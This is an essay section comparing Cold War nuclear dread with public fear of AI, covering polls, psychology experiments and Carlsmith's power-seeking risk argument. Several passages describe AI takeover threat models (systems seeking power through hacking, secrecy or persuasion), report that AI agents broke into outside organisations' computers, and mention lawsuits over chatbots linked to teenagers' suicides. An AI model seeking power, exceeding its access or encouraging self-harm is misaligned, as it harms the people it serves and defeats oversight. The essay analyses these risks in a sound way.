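### People whom AI may already have harmed

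AI does have victims with names. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Their families sued the makers, alleging that the chatbots were to blame. Other people have lost work to AI or found faked sexual images of themselves online. People who lose jobs often can't tell whether AI was the reason, so these victims are harder to identify.

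The public takes AI's present harms more seriously than extinction, or at least thinks them likelier. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three headline experiments, run in the United States and Britain in 2024, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For these experiments, ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

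Some critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared it would distract people from AI's present harms. The experiment with two bombs gives some reason to expect this, since a smaller harm can look acceptable next to a larger one. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it. Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms barely changed, with small increases in some tests and small decreases in others.

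The third experiment asked 4,800 Americans how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it happened. They thought present harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about the same. Those ratings put the possible end of humanity on a level with biased software, which taken at face value is extreme insensitivity to numbers. The scale must explain part of this, because it stopped at ten, and a person who had given job losses an eight had only two points left for everything worse.

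The University of Zurich concluded in a caption to its press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. The ratings don't quite show that, because people may simply have thought, correctly, that losing jobs was more probable.

### Messages about jobs and children

The strongest claim that extinction fails to move the public comes from people who want the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Fifteen times, each participant saw four random messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did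 modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI's risks. The other two work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no wish to play it down. But they argue for campaigning on everyday harms, and this result supports their work. The study tested three messages per theme, which is a small sample of what one could say about extinction.

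The method can only rank messages against one another. A person terrified of extinction might still choose a message about jobs, because she can picture what a law on jobs would do. So the test doesn't measure fear, and people could fear extinction a good deal even if the message about it ranked last.

It isn't clear that named victims account for the ranking, either. People in discussion groups repeatedly brought up Setzer and Raine as the worst that could happen, which suggests that the two boys had made the danger to children easy to recall. But jobs ranked above children, and no worker who lost a job to AI is nearly as famous. An earlier survey by the foundation, in June 2025, also found that 60 percent of people in five countries worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, before Raine's death was in the news. People seem to respond most to what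 could happen to them or their family, whether or not they know of a victim.

Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea, which they call the self-reference effect, to explain why nuclear war was different. They argue that nuclear war was not remote from experience because millions of people in the 1980s still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation works well for Europe and Japan but less well for Americans, who dreaded nuclear war even though they had never been bombed at home on a large scale.

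### Whether sympathy carries over

A hydrogen bomb had made the crew of the Lucky Dragon ill, so sympathy for them could turn into fear of hydrogen bombs without any theory to connect the two. A chatbot that encourages a desperate boy does a different kind of harm from an AI takeover, and someone could wish the chatbot had never existed without becoming any more worried about human extinction.

The makers of these chatbots did not intend them to harm children, but if the lawsuits are right, they failed to control what their products told a child. Someone who sees the cases this way may start to wonder what else AI companies can't control. But most people would probably conclude that the companies were careless, or that children shouldn't have chatbots.

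The evidence on whether sympathy for named victims turns into a larger fear is thin and mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when each death made the news, and in August 2025, after the Raine family's lawsuit, searches for "AI regulation" also rose from near zero. Searches for "AI extinction" had a small peak that month, which they attributed to the same news. That peak could mean that some sympathy was turning into a larger fear, or just that a few more people were searching for AI topics while AI was in the news.

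Hoes and Gilardi found that people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, which suggests that worry about one doesn't necessarily come with worry about the other. Their article reports how headlines about extinction affected concern about present harms, but not how headlines about present harms affected concern about extinction, which is the more relevant result here. Someone could calculate that effect in an afternoon, because one group read only about present harms before rating existential risks and the data are public.

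Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws will carry over to catastrophic risks even if feelings don't. A government that responds to the deaths of teenagers might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm, and the same rules could later help reduce those risks. If the plan worked, people would be safer even though they still didn't dread the danger. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

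Sympathy for a victim can also turn into anger. In a 2005 study that Small and colleagues describe, Small and Loewenstein found that people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished him more. The families' lawsuits name companies whose chief executives are well known. A newspaper reader moved by Adam Raine's death can be furious with those executives, and may never come to fear the AI itself.

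## The enemy: a hostile state, and a machine that acts by itself

An American who feared nuclear war in 1955 could name the country that would start it, explain what it wanted and describe how its bombers would come. Psychologists call this an enemy image, a shared view of an opponent as hostile, unified and acting on purpose. It gives people something specific to fear. People who fear AI don't agree on who or what the enemy is, and a loss of control might not involve an enemy.

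### Trees along a Russian road

In the summer of 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who had left Moscow as a child and still spoke Russian, travelled around the Soviet Union and talked to ordinary people. He found that they saw the United States much as Americans saw the Soviet Union, and in an article the following year he called this a mirror image. People on each side thought the other government was the aggressor, couldn't be trusted, and had a policy close to madness. They also thought it deceived and exploited its own people, who didn't really support it.

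Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints one of Bronfenbrenner's stories about American schoolchildren. A child asked why the Russians had trees along a road, and he put the question back to the class. One child suggested that the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road. Another thought they made work for prisoners. But when he asked about the trees along American roads, the children said they gave shade and kept the dust down. Presumably nobody had taught them about Russian trees. They inferred their answers from a general idea of the country.

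Adults made similar mistakes in experiments described in *Enemy Images*, a teaching manual by Psychologists for Social Responsibility. In a 1987 study, American students read about a country's actions. Some copies called the country Australia, and others called it the Soviet Union. The text said the country denied beaming radio broadcasts into China. Students who read the Soviet version were almost four times as likely as those who read the Australian version to remember that the country had beamed them. In another study, students chose motives for real Soviet actions, and about 60 percent tended to pick the most negative ones, even for a halt to nuclear testing.

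Experts did little better. Subscribers to a journal on international security, some of them government advisers, read about an imaginary Soviet move into Iran. Whether the move responded to a threat hardly affected what they recommended. Their existing beliefs about the Soviet Union predicted their recommendations much better.

The organisation behind the manual campaigns for peace and wants to weaken enemy images, so it had reason to choose studies that make suspicion look foolish, though some suspicion of the Soviet government was sensible. The studies measured memory, motives and advice, but not fear. They do show how an enemy image can sustain itself, because people who hold one tend to find evidence for it even in conciliatory acts.

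### Disliking the Russians and expecting a war

If the enemy image had produced nuclear dread directly, the two should have risen and fallen together. Smith, in *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, collected polls in which Americans rated Russia on a card with ten boxes, from plus 5 for a country they liked very much to minus 5 for one they disliked very much. These are some of the results:

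| Date | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| October 1953 | 0.9% | 88.5% |
| September 1954 | 0.4% | 91.1% |
| December 1956 | 1.9% | 86.4% |
| July 1973 | 19.3% | 29.7% |
| March 1977 | 12.4% | 47.5% |
| January 1980 | 4% | 73% |
| March 1982 | 7.3% | 61.0% |

Between October 1953 and November 1957, the share of Americans expecting a world war within five years fell by more than a third. Dislike of Russia barely changed over roughly the same period. So people could keep seeing the Soviet Union as an enemy while becoming much less convinced that it was about to attack. This fits well with Mueller's finding that expectations of war followed the hostile acts of the previous two months. Seeing the Soviet Union as an enemy probably made each new hostile act alarming, but people calmed down between them.

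Polls from before and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 show the same thing in more detail. The Roper polling company asked Americans what Russia's main objective was. In autumn 1979, 55 percent said global domination, but only 18 percent thought Russia would risk a major war to get it. The share who thought it would risk war rose to 39 percent in February 1980, then fell to 28 percent by November. Hardly anyone thought Russia only wanted to protect itself, before the invasion (9 percent) or after it (5 percent). Most people had already decided what the enemy wanted, and the invasion mainly changed their view of how far it would go.

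People who worry about AI have no settled view of an enemy to help them interpret the news. When an AI system does something alarming, they first have to decide whether it was an attack, a fault or somebody's carelessness.

### Harm that somebody meant

That decision matters because people seem to see intended harm as larger. Susan Fiske, who had reviewed the surveys on nuclear war in the 1980s, later tested this with Daniel Ames in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). They asked people to read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that it was a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder. The loss was the same in both versions, but according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, the 80 participants judged the harm 39 percent larger when it was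 intentional.

The next experiments asked for a sum of money, which avoided the objections that "harm" is a vague word and that being cheated by your employer is worse than being unlucky. Participants read about a town that had run short of water, then watched the costs appear quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people who thought a drought was responsible estimated the total to within about $100. Those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated it by about $2,200, and paying people to be accurate did not remove the bias.

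Ames and Fiske found that the wish to blame someone accounted for the whole effect. If the effect holds for larger harms, a city deliberately destroyed by an enemy should seem a greater loss than one destroyed by a machine fault, even if the same number of people die. But the participants were judging small amounts of damage that had already happened, so their estimates are evidence about blame and only indirect evidence about fear.

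It also makes sense to fear an opponent more than a drought, because an opponent looks for ways around people's defenses. An AI system might do the same if it is pursuing a goal and people are in the way. By this reasoning, an AI that acts against people should frighten them about as much as a hostile state with the same abilities. But if the extra alarm comes from wanting to blame someone, whether an AI causes it depends on whether people can blame a machine.

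### Goals without hatred

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, such as running programs or sending messages. A threat from such agents would differ from a drought because the agents would choose what to do. But unlike the Soviet Union, they would have no territory, capital city or leader whose face could appear on a magazine cover. They also wouldn't have to hate anyone to cause harm, just as the builders in Harris's talk kill ants without hating them.

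*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) studied what sorts of mind people see in different beings. Its online surveys had 13 characters, including a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey compared all 78 possible pairs on one question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain. The answers about 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and rage, and Agency, which included planning, memory and self-control. Together these explained 97 percent of the variation in the ratings. People saw God as having a lot of Agency but little Experience. According to Theriault and Young (2014), they may also see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

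Survey respondents also judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated at 0.82 with Agency and only 0.22 with Experience. This suggests that people might be able to blame a machine for what it does even if they think it feels nothing, but the surveys covered only 13 characters, and only one was a machine.

It might still make the AI a poor enemy. In this scheme, rage belongs to Experience and planning to Agency. The Soviet Union had both in the enemy image, since it was hostile and it plotted. If people credit a machine only with Agency, they see it as able to plan but not to feel the hostility they expect from an enemy. Later researchers have disputed the two groups, and a summary quoted by Bownds (2017) gives three instead, called body, heart and mind. Hatred would presumably fall under heart and planning under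 mind, so the two would still be separate.

Chatbots seem to people to have more of a mind than older machines did. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two thirds thought there was at least some chance that it had conscious experiences. People who used it more were more inclined to think so. But this doesn't make them any more likely to see it as an enemy, because it comes across as patient, polite and eager to help.

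Few Americans in 1955 had ever talked to a Russian. When Bronfenbrenner did, he learned that ordinary Russians were less menacing than Americans at home imagined. Talking to a chatbot is less informative. Companies train their assistants to be polite, so the politeness is weak evidence about how a more capable system would behave if it had goals of its own. But it is hard to fear something that apologises so often, and its manners can soothe even people who know they come from training.

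### Who the enemy would be

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing it. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose AI agents. Another 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen. AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations that summer, which may have raised the share who chose them. That share is still large for an enemy that most people had never thought about a few years earlier.

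People who misuse AI are easier to fear because they are familiar. People can already picture a terrorist or a fraudster, and AI only gives him a better tool. They recognise his motives and know roughly what to do about him. But there could be thousands of such people with nothing in common except the software, so they don't form a single opponent.

The companies that build AI have names, headquarters and well-known leaders. In the same poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Distrust this widespread could easily become anger, but it isn't the fear that someone means to kill you. These leaders are also confusing as enemies, because several of them signed the 2023 statement about extinction, which warned the public about their own product. Some people conclude that the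 warning is a sales pitch, which leaves them more hostile to the companies and less worried about the machine.

A rival state fits the old image of an enemy best. China has a territory, an army and a leader, and Americans have had decades to form an opinion of it. Anyone who thinks of AI mainly as a race with China already has a complete image of the enemy, but the catastrophe they imagine is China winning. If people lost control of an AI system, it might make little difference which country's system it was.

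The remaining candidate is the AI itself, which is the least familiar and matters most for a loss of control. If Ames and Fiske are right that blame magnifies harm, the human candidates are easier to dread, because people know how to blame them. A machine whose goals have drifted slightly from human ones falls somewhere between the drought and the man who diverted the water, and where people place it will probably depend on how much of a mind they think it has.

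People can be afraid of AI without agreeing on an enemy. Most people in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival, although they disagreed about who would threaten it. But whom people blame affects what they want done. Those who blame terrorists want policing, those who blame the companies want lawsuits and regulation, and those who blame China may want American companies to move faster. Cold War Americans also disagreed about what to do, but they mostly agreed about whom they feared.

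### Fear that needed no Russians

Much nuclear fear had nothing to do with a foreign attack. In the late 1950s American parents worried about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in the fallout from nuclear tests. It settled on pastures and, because it is chemically similar to calcium, passed into cows' milk and built up in children's bones and teeth. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis gathered around 300,000 baby teeth to measure how much children had absorbed. A good part of that fallout came from American tests, as did the ash that fell on the Japanese crew of the Lucky Dragon.

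Writers and film-makers often left the enemy out as well. The war in *On the Beach* reaches Russia by mistake, after Egypt bombs Washington and London with Russian-made aircraft. *The Day After* never makes clear which side fired first. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, a fault in American equipment sends bombers to Moscow, and in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* a deranged American general sends them. Real accidents happened too. In January 1966 an American bomber broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares and dropped four hydrogen bombs. None caused a nuclear explosion, but two scattered plutonium over the area.

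These cases are strong evidence against the idea that dread needs a villain. *Fail-Safe* is an especially strong example, since its danger comes from a machine that harms people without intending to, and the book frightened readers enough to become a bestseller.

The enemy still mattered in fears of accidental nuclear war. The bombers in *Fail-Safe* are in the air because of the Soviet Union, and an accident could start a war only because each side expected the other to attack. The fear of fallout in milk was closer to a fear of poison than of war, but parents could still find out which government had tested a bomb and write to it. In each of these nuclear cases, a person or an office could have decided otherwise. AI companies could fill that role for people who worry about loss of control, although so far people seem to blame the companies mostly for other things.

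### What the enemy did for the arms budget

Even if an enemy image makes a danger easier to feel, it may not make people safer. In 1978, 29 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too little on the military. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 60 percent did. Frightened people had asked for more weapons, including more of the nuclear weapons they feared.

Officials' images of the enemy also matched their policies. Posen (1987), in *Competing Images of the Soviet Union*, wrote that the Reagan administration saw the Soviet Union as a state much like Nazi Germany: expansionist by nature, heavily armed and hard to deter. Most of the arms control community and the NATO allies took a milder view. Shimko, in *Images and Arms Control*, found that even within the administration, officials' perceptions of the Soviet Union corresponded to their positions on particular arms treaties.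 Jackson, in *Soviet Images of the U.S. as Nuclear Adversary 1969–1979*, linked the harshest official Soviet views of the United States to calls for a greater ability to fight a nuclear war.

When both sides think this way, each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for an attack. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, commander of the American bomber force, predicted that the Soviet Union would have twice as many long-range bombers as the United States by 1959. Psychologists for Social Responsibility point out that the United States never fell behind, and at one time had five times as many. They suspect that the prediction helped justify the American build-up.

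The public was less predictable than this suggests, since hostility toward the Soviet Union could accompany support for either more missiles or fewer. By March 1982 the share who thought the military got too little money had fallen back to 31 percent, although 61 percent still had an unfavourable view of Russia. A large majority supported a nuclear freeze at about the same time. Nincic's explanation, in *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites*, is that Americans usually wanted both toughness and conciliation, and asked for whichever one the president seemed to be neglecting. *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending* (2003) likewise found that public opinion reacted to changes in American belligerence but not Soviet belligerence. That finding is hard to reconcile with the jump after Afghanistan, unless people were responding to how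 their own government reacted.

For AI this risk seems larger. If Americans come to fear AI through an image of China, the natural response is to build more powerful systems sooner, and those systems could themselves cause the catastrophe. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI riskier were also more supportive of its military use, which is consistent with this. So far, though, most Americans don't seem to want a race. In the Quinnipiac poll, which came out amid debate about competition with China, 47 percent wanted American companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop for now. An advocate who wants the public to dread AI more might do well to leave the enemy vague.

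### Not knowing what it wants

A vague enemy might even be more frightening than a definite one. Soviet leaders wanted to stay alive, and Americans knew it, so the threat of retaliation could work. Nobody knows what would deter a machine with unknown goals, or whether anyone could bargain with it.

Some psychology research supports this. In a 2016 experiment, Archy de Berker and colleagues had 45 volunteers guess whether a snake was under a rock on a computer screen, and gave them a painful electric shock whenever there was a snake. The volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about 50 percent, and less stressed when they knew a shock was coming. A known enemy may also be easier to live with than misfortunes that could come from anywhere. Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild reported in 2010 that when people felt they had little control over the hazards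 in their lives, thinking about a powerful enemy made the world seem less risky to them.

But a machine's ability to plan doesn't seem to unsettle people much on its own. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people about a computer that could feel, one that could plan and act by itself, and an ordinary one. People found the computer that could feel more unnerving than the one that could plan. The danger researchers consider most plausible is an AI that takes over without feeling anything. That AI is closer to the planning computer, so it may be less creepy than the ones in films. However, being unnerved by a computer is very different from dreading it, and nobody had suggested to the participants that the computer might harm them.

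Another difference between the electric shocks and an AI catastrophe probably matters more. The volunteers had already felt a shock, so they knew what to expect and were uncertain only about whether another would come. Someone who worries about an AI with unknown goals doesn't know whether a catastrophe will come or what it would be like.

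## How the catastrophe would happen, and how well each danger is established

A child could understand how a nuclear disaster would happen. People who warn about losing control of AI have to rely on an argument, and every step of it is open to doubt. That may make the danger harder to feel. It may also mean the danger is less certain, in which case weaker dread would be reasonable.

### From the order to the explosion

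By the mid-1960s, a nuclear attack would have taken less than an hour from the order to the explosions. American crews could launch a land-based missile within minutes of receiving an order, and it would reach the Soviet Union about half an hour later. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner.

Each physical step of a nuclear attack had worked in practice. Bombs had destroyed two cities, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both flown long-range missiles since the late 1950s. On 6 May 1962 the American submarine Ethan Allen showed that the parts worked together when it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead, which flew more than 1,800 kilometres and exploded over the Pacific.

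But this speed was fairly new. When Americans' expectation of a world war peaked in March 1951, an attack would have come by bomber and taken many hours, so speed can't be what made people expect a war. It may have made the danger harder to live with, because people could have been killed on any evening.

The human decisions that would lead to a nuclear catastrophe were less certain. No leader had ordered a nuclear strike on another nuclear power, and nobody knew whether one explosion would lead to thousands. The final step, from a large war to human extinction, depended on calculations such as those about nuclear winter, though these concerned weapons that already existed. There was overwhelming evidence that the bomb could destroy a city, but much weaker evidence that it could end humanity.

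### Six premises and a product

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the path to an AI catastrophe in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He gave six premises about what would happen by 2070, with a probability for each. He was writing before ChatGPT, so his numbers are now of historical interest.

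| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Nearest equivalent for nuclear war in 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Bombs and missiles existed |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Both governments had deployed them |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | None, since a bomb does its damage when it works as intended |
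| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | A leader orders a strike, or an accident sets one off |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | One strike leads to a full exchange |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The war ends civilisation or the species |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying all six (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives the chance of the whole sequence, about 5 percent. Carlsmith had to estimate every step for AI, whereas the first two steps toward nuclear war had already happened by 1962.

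Small changes in confidence make a large difference to the result. The product would have been 12 percent if Carlsmith had been ten percentage points more confident in each of the first five premises, and under 2 percent if he had been ten points less confident. It is hard to see how anyone could show that 40 percent is a better estimate than 50 for the third premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

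Carlsmith also warned that multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People may be reluctant to give any premise more than 90 percent, for example. Six premises at 90 percent give a product of 53 percent, and ten give 35, so dividing an argument into more steps can make its conclusion look less likely. But he didn't think fewer steps would necessarily be better, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. The number of steps is partly the writer's choice, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers closely related ground, adds a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith also pointed out that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so his 5 percent was a lower bound.

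### A probability with nothing to picture

Someone who accepts the 5 percent still doesn't know what catastrophe to imagine. Carlsmith listed eleven factors that could affect whether a system gained power, including secrecy, hacking, money, control of automated factories and influence over politicians. He expected any real case to involve others that would be hard to foresee. A system might even gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. People who had permanently lost power might be dead, or alive with as little say in the world as chimpanzees have now. The catastrophe could happen in any year before 2070.

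Nuclear risk was also a product of uncertain steps, so the multiplication alone can't be stopping people from feeling the danger of AI. In the 1980s Fiske multiplied people's estimates of the chance of a war by their estimates of the chance of dying in it. But those people could skip the earlier steps and imagine the last one, a bomb exploding over their city. The last premise of Carlsmith's argument is a definition, which gives readers no such event to imagine.

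### Fifty years

People also find it hard to fear something that may be decades away. Harris complained in his 2016 talk that AI researchers' most common reassurance to the public was that superintelligent machines were 50 or 100 years off. One researcher had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Harris thought the timing was irrelevant because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such machines safely, and if that also takes 50 years, work would need to start at once.

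This is a good reason to begin the research, but it gives people less reason to feel dread. In 1962 a nuclear war could have started that same night, whereas a listener in 2016 was right not to fear that a superintelligent machine would take over by morning.

Harris borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose an alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in 50 years and that people should get ready. Harris thought everyone would feel more urgency than they do about AI. He is probably right, but the message would also make people sure that something was coming, and tell them when it would arrive and who was coming. Most people who feel calm about AI have no such certainty, no date and no specific beings in mind. The analogy shows that people can be alarmed by an event 50 years away if they are sure of it, which makes distance in time look less important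 than uncertainty.

Climate scientists had already seen the same lack of alarm about global warming, which Weber (2006) tried to explain in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. She distinguished between learning about a risk by living with it and learning about it from someone else's description. Recent personal experience strongly affects how people judge a risk. Descriptions of something delayed, abstract and statistical tend not to alarm them, and people who aren't alarmed don't take precautions.

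Learning from experience is unreliable for rare events. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, someone who lives with that risk for 30 years has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. Most people who judged by experience alone would therefore conclude that the risk was zero. Weber concluded that people usually worry too little about unlikely events, given their probability, but too much when one has just happened.

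The Association for Psychological Science described a similar gap in an article about her work. It said most Americans did not think they personally needed to worry about global warming, even if they believed it was happening or soon would be.

Americans had learned about nuclear war mostly from descriptions too, but they had experienced related things, such as air-raid sirens, drills under school desks, newsreels of tests and, for some veterans, the sight of flattened cities in Europe and Japan. Nobody holds drills for a loss of control over AI, and it isn't clear what people would practise.

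Weber thought worry might be necessary for people to act against global warming, but not sufficient. She also cautioned that raising concern about one danger could lower concern about others.

### Unlikely but terrible

A survey from October 2023 suggests that many people grasp how bad an AI catastrophe would be but doubt that it will happen. If they were calm because they had failed to grasp how bad it would be, they should rate its damage too low. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, questioned 396 registered American voters and 118 researchers who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated 18 things that advanced AI might cause within "a decade or two", such as job losses, terrorist attacks or a war with China, using one slider for likelihood, from 0 to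 100 percent, and another for impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

Three of the scenarios were existential: a world government run by AI against most people's wishes, the collapse of civilisation, and human extinction. Both groups rated these as substantially less likely than the other harms but more damaging. The voters thought these three scenarios were more likely than the experts did, and they generally rated AI's harms as more likely and worse.

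Gruetzemacher and colleagues' damage ratings differ from those Hoes and Gilardi later collected, in which Americans rated the impact of existential and present harms about the same. The two surveys used different scenarios and scales, so it's hard to know which to trust. If Gruetzemacher and colleagues' ratings are more accurate, voters were distinguishing fairly sensibly between how bad an event would be and how likely it was.

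The experts' lower estimates are harder to interpret. The researchers wrote to 8,000 people, but only about 1.5 percent took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't claim to know whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. But a voter who had heard that many experts thought extinction unlikely had some reason to feel calm. The survey covered likelihood and impact, so it didn't measure how many voters felt dread.

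### Convinced in the head

Doubt about the argument can't fully explain the lack of dread, because some people accept the argument and still feel little. Harris admitted in his talk that he was one of them. Carlsmith describes his own case in more detail in his 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. When he first heard about the risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously and worked for a time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but the danger still felt abstract. He associated nuclear war with flames and charred cities, and pandemics with sores and body bags. For AI he could only come up with "um … nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. Late one night he asked someone passing through the institute's kitchen how he should picture the AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

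Carlsmith met many others who were convinced by the argument but still felt that life would go on as normal. At first he thought this might be a sign that the argument was wrong. He changed his mind partly because he kept feeling surprised by things he had predicted. For example, he had fully expected language models to improve fast, but when he first used one of the new ones, he reacted in part as if he had only just found out. He also had a nightmare in which a new AI system handed each person in a crowd a message that no ordinary intelligence could have written. In the dream he thought that it was just as "they" had said, although in waking life he was one of the people who had been saying it.

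By his averaging rule, people who expect to become more alarmed should be more alarmed already, and he used it to criticise his own report. He had put the chance that powerful, planning systems would exist by 2070 at 65 percent and the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, which implied about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if the systems did exist (5 divided by 65). When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent chance would warrant, so he decided that 5 percent had been too low.

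The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose someone's estimate is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will later be *x* times as high. The possible later estimates have to average out to *p*, so *q* times *xp* can't be more than *p*, and *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Nobody should think their estimate has more than a 50 percent chance of doubling. Carlsmith's more than doubled soon after he published the report. His extreme example was the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should be at least 99.99 percent sure that they will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2 percent.

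### Whether later fear is a reason for fear now

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to beliefs, and dread is a feeling. A woman who has booked a parachute jump may be calm at breakfast even though she knows she will be terrified at the aircraft door. This is consistent, because her estimate of the danger is the same at both times. Carlsmith's argument applies to feelings only when the later fear includes a judgement about likelihood that the present calm leaves out. That seems to have been true in his own case, since he noticed that his gut had been treating advanced AI as "probably fake somehow".

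The later judgement also has to be the better one. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a phobia of flying, who know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they board, and who shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. Still, he generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more by then. One check might be to ask whether the fear would rise even if the danger were low. The phobic passenger is afraid on every flight, so her fear isn't evidence about this one. Similarly, if someone would be shaken by any sufficiently impressive machine, safe or not, their fear isn't evidence that a particular machine is dangerous.

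In the early 1950s, the share of Americans who expected a world war jumped within days when China entered the Korean War, and then fell again. Someone who knew in advance that a crisis would alarm them would have faced a difficult choice between adopting the alarm early and waiting for it to pass. No world war followed, but that doesn't prove the alarm was excessive, because a war may have been quite likely.

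Some people can also reasonably expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10 percent. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive and would probably be safe should expect a similarly modest increase, but a jump to 50 percent would need some other explanation.

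A commenter on the essay described the opposite pattern, in which the remaining risk falls as time passes. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of striking in each of the next 25 years, the chance that it strikes at some point in that period is 22 percent at the start and 14 percent after ten quiet years. The Cold War was a little like this, since each year without a nuclear war gave people some reason to relax. A quiet year is less reassuring about AI, because the systems are more capable at the end of it.

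Carlsmith's argument is therefore most useful to people who have given a low probability and suspect they won't stand by it. Someone who has already thought about the future systems and settled on 10 percent has no reason to feel worse because of it. Carlsmith also didn't recommend that everyone try to imagine the catastrophe vividly, because people have to stay motivated and avoid depression.

### When less has happened

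People may have felt less dread about AI because it had done less harm. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, made this case in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023), a few weeks after the 2023 extinction statement. He pointed out that COVID-19 had killed almost seven million people, and that nuclear weapons had killed on a huge scale and brought the world close to annihilation in 1962. He thought AI was nowhere near able to do such damage, because existing systems carried out specific tasks, couldn't plan a complicated series of goals, and had too little access to essential infrastructure.

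Part of Eisikovits's case is out of date. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and in 2026 some of them broke into the computers of outside organisations. His comparison of the death tolls still holds, but he used past harm to answer a statement about future risk. By the same test, the atomic bomb would not have counted as a serious danger in June 1945, because it had not yet killed anyone. The physicists who feared it then had more than a philosophical argument. They had run a nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942 and could calculate what a faster one would do, whereas nobody can calculate what goals a more capable AI system will have.

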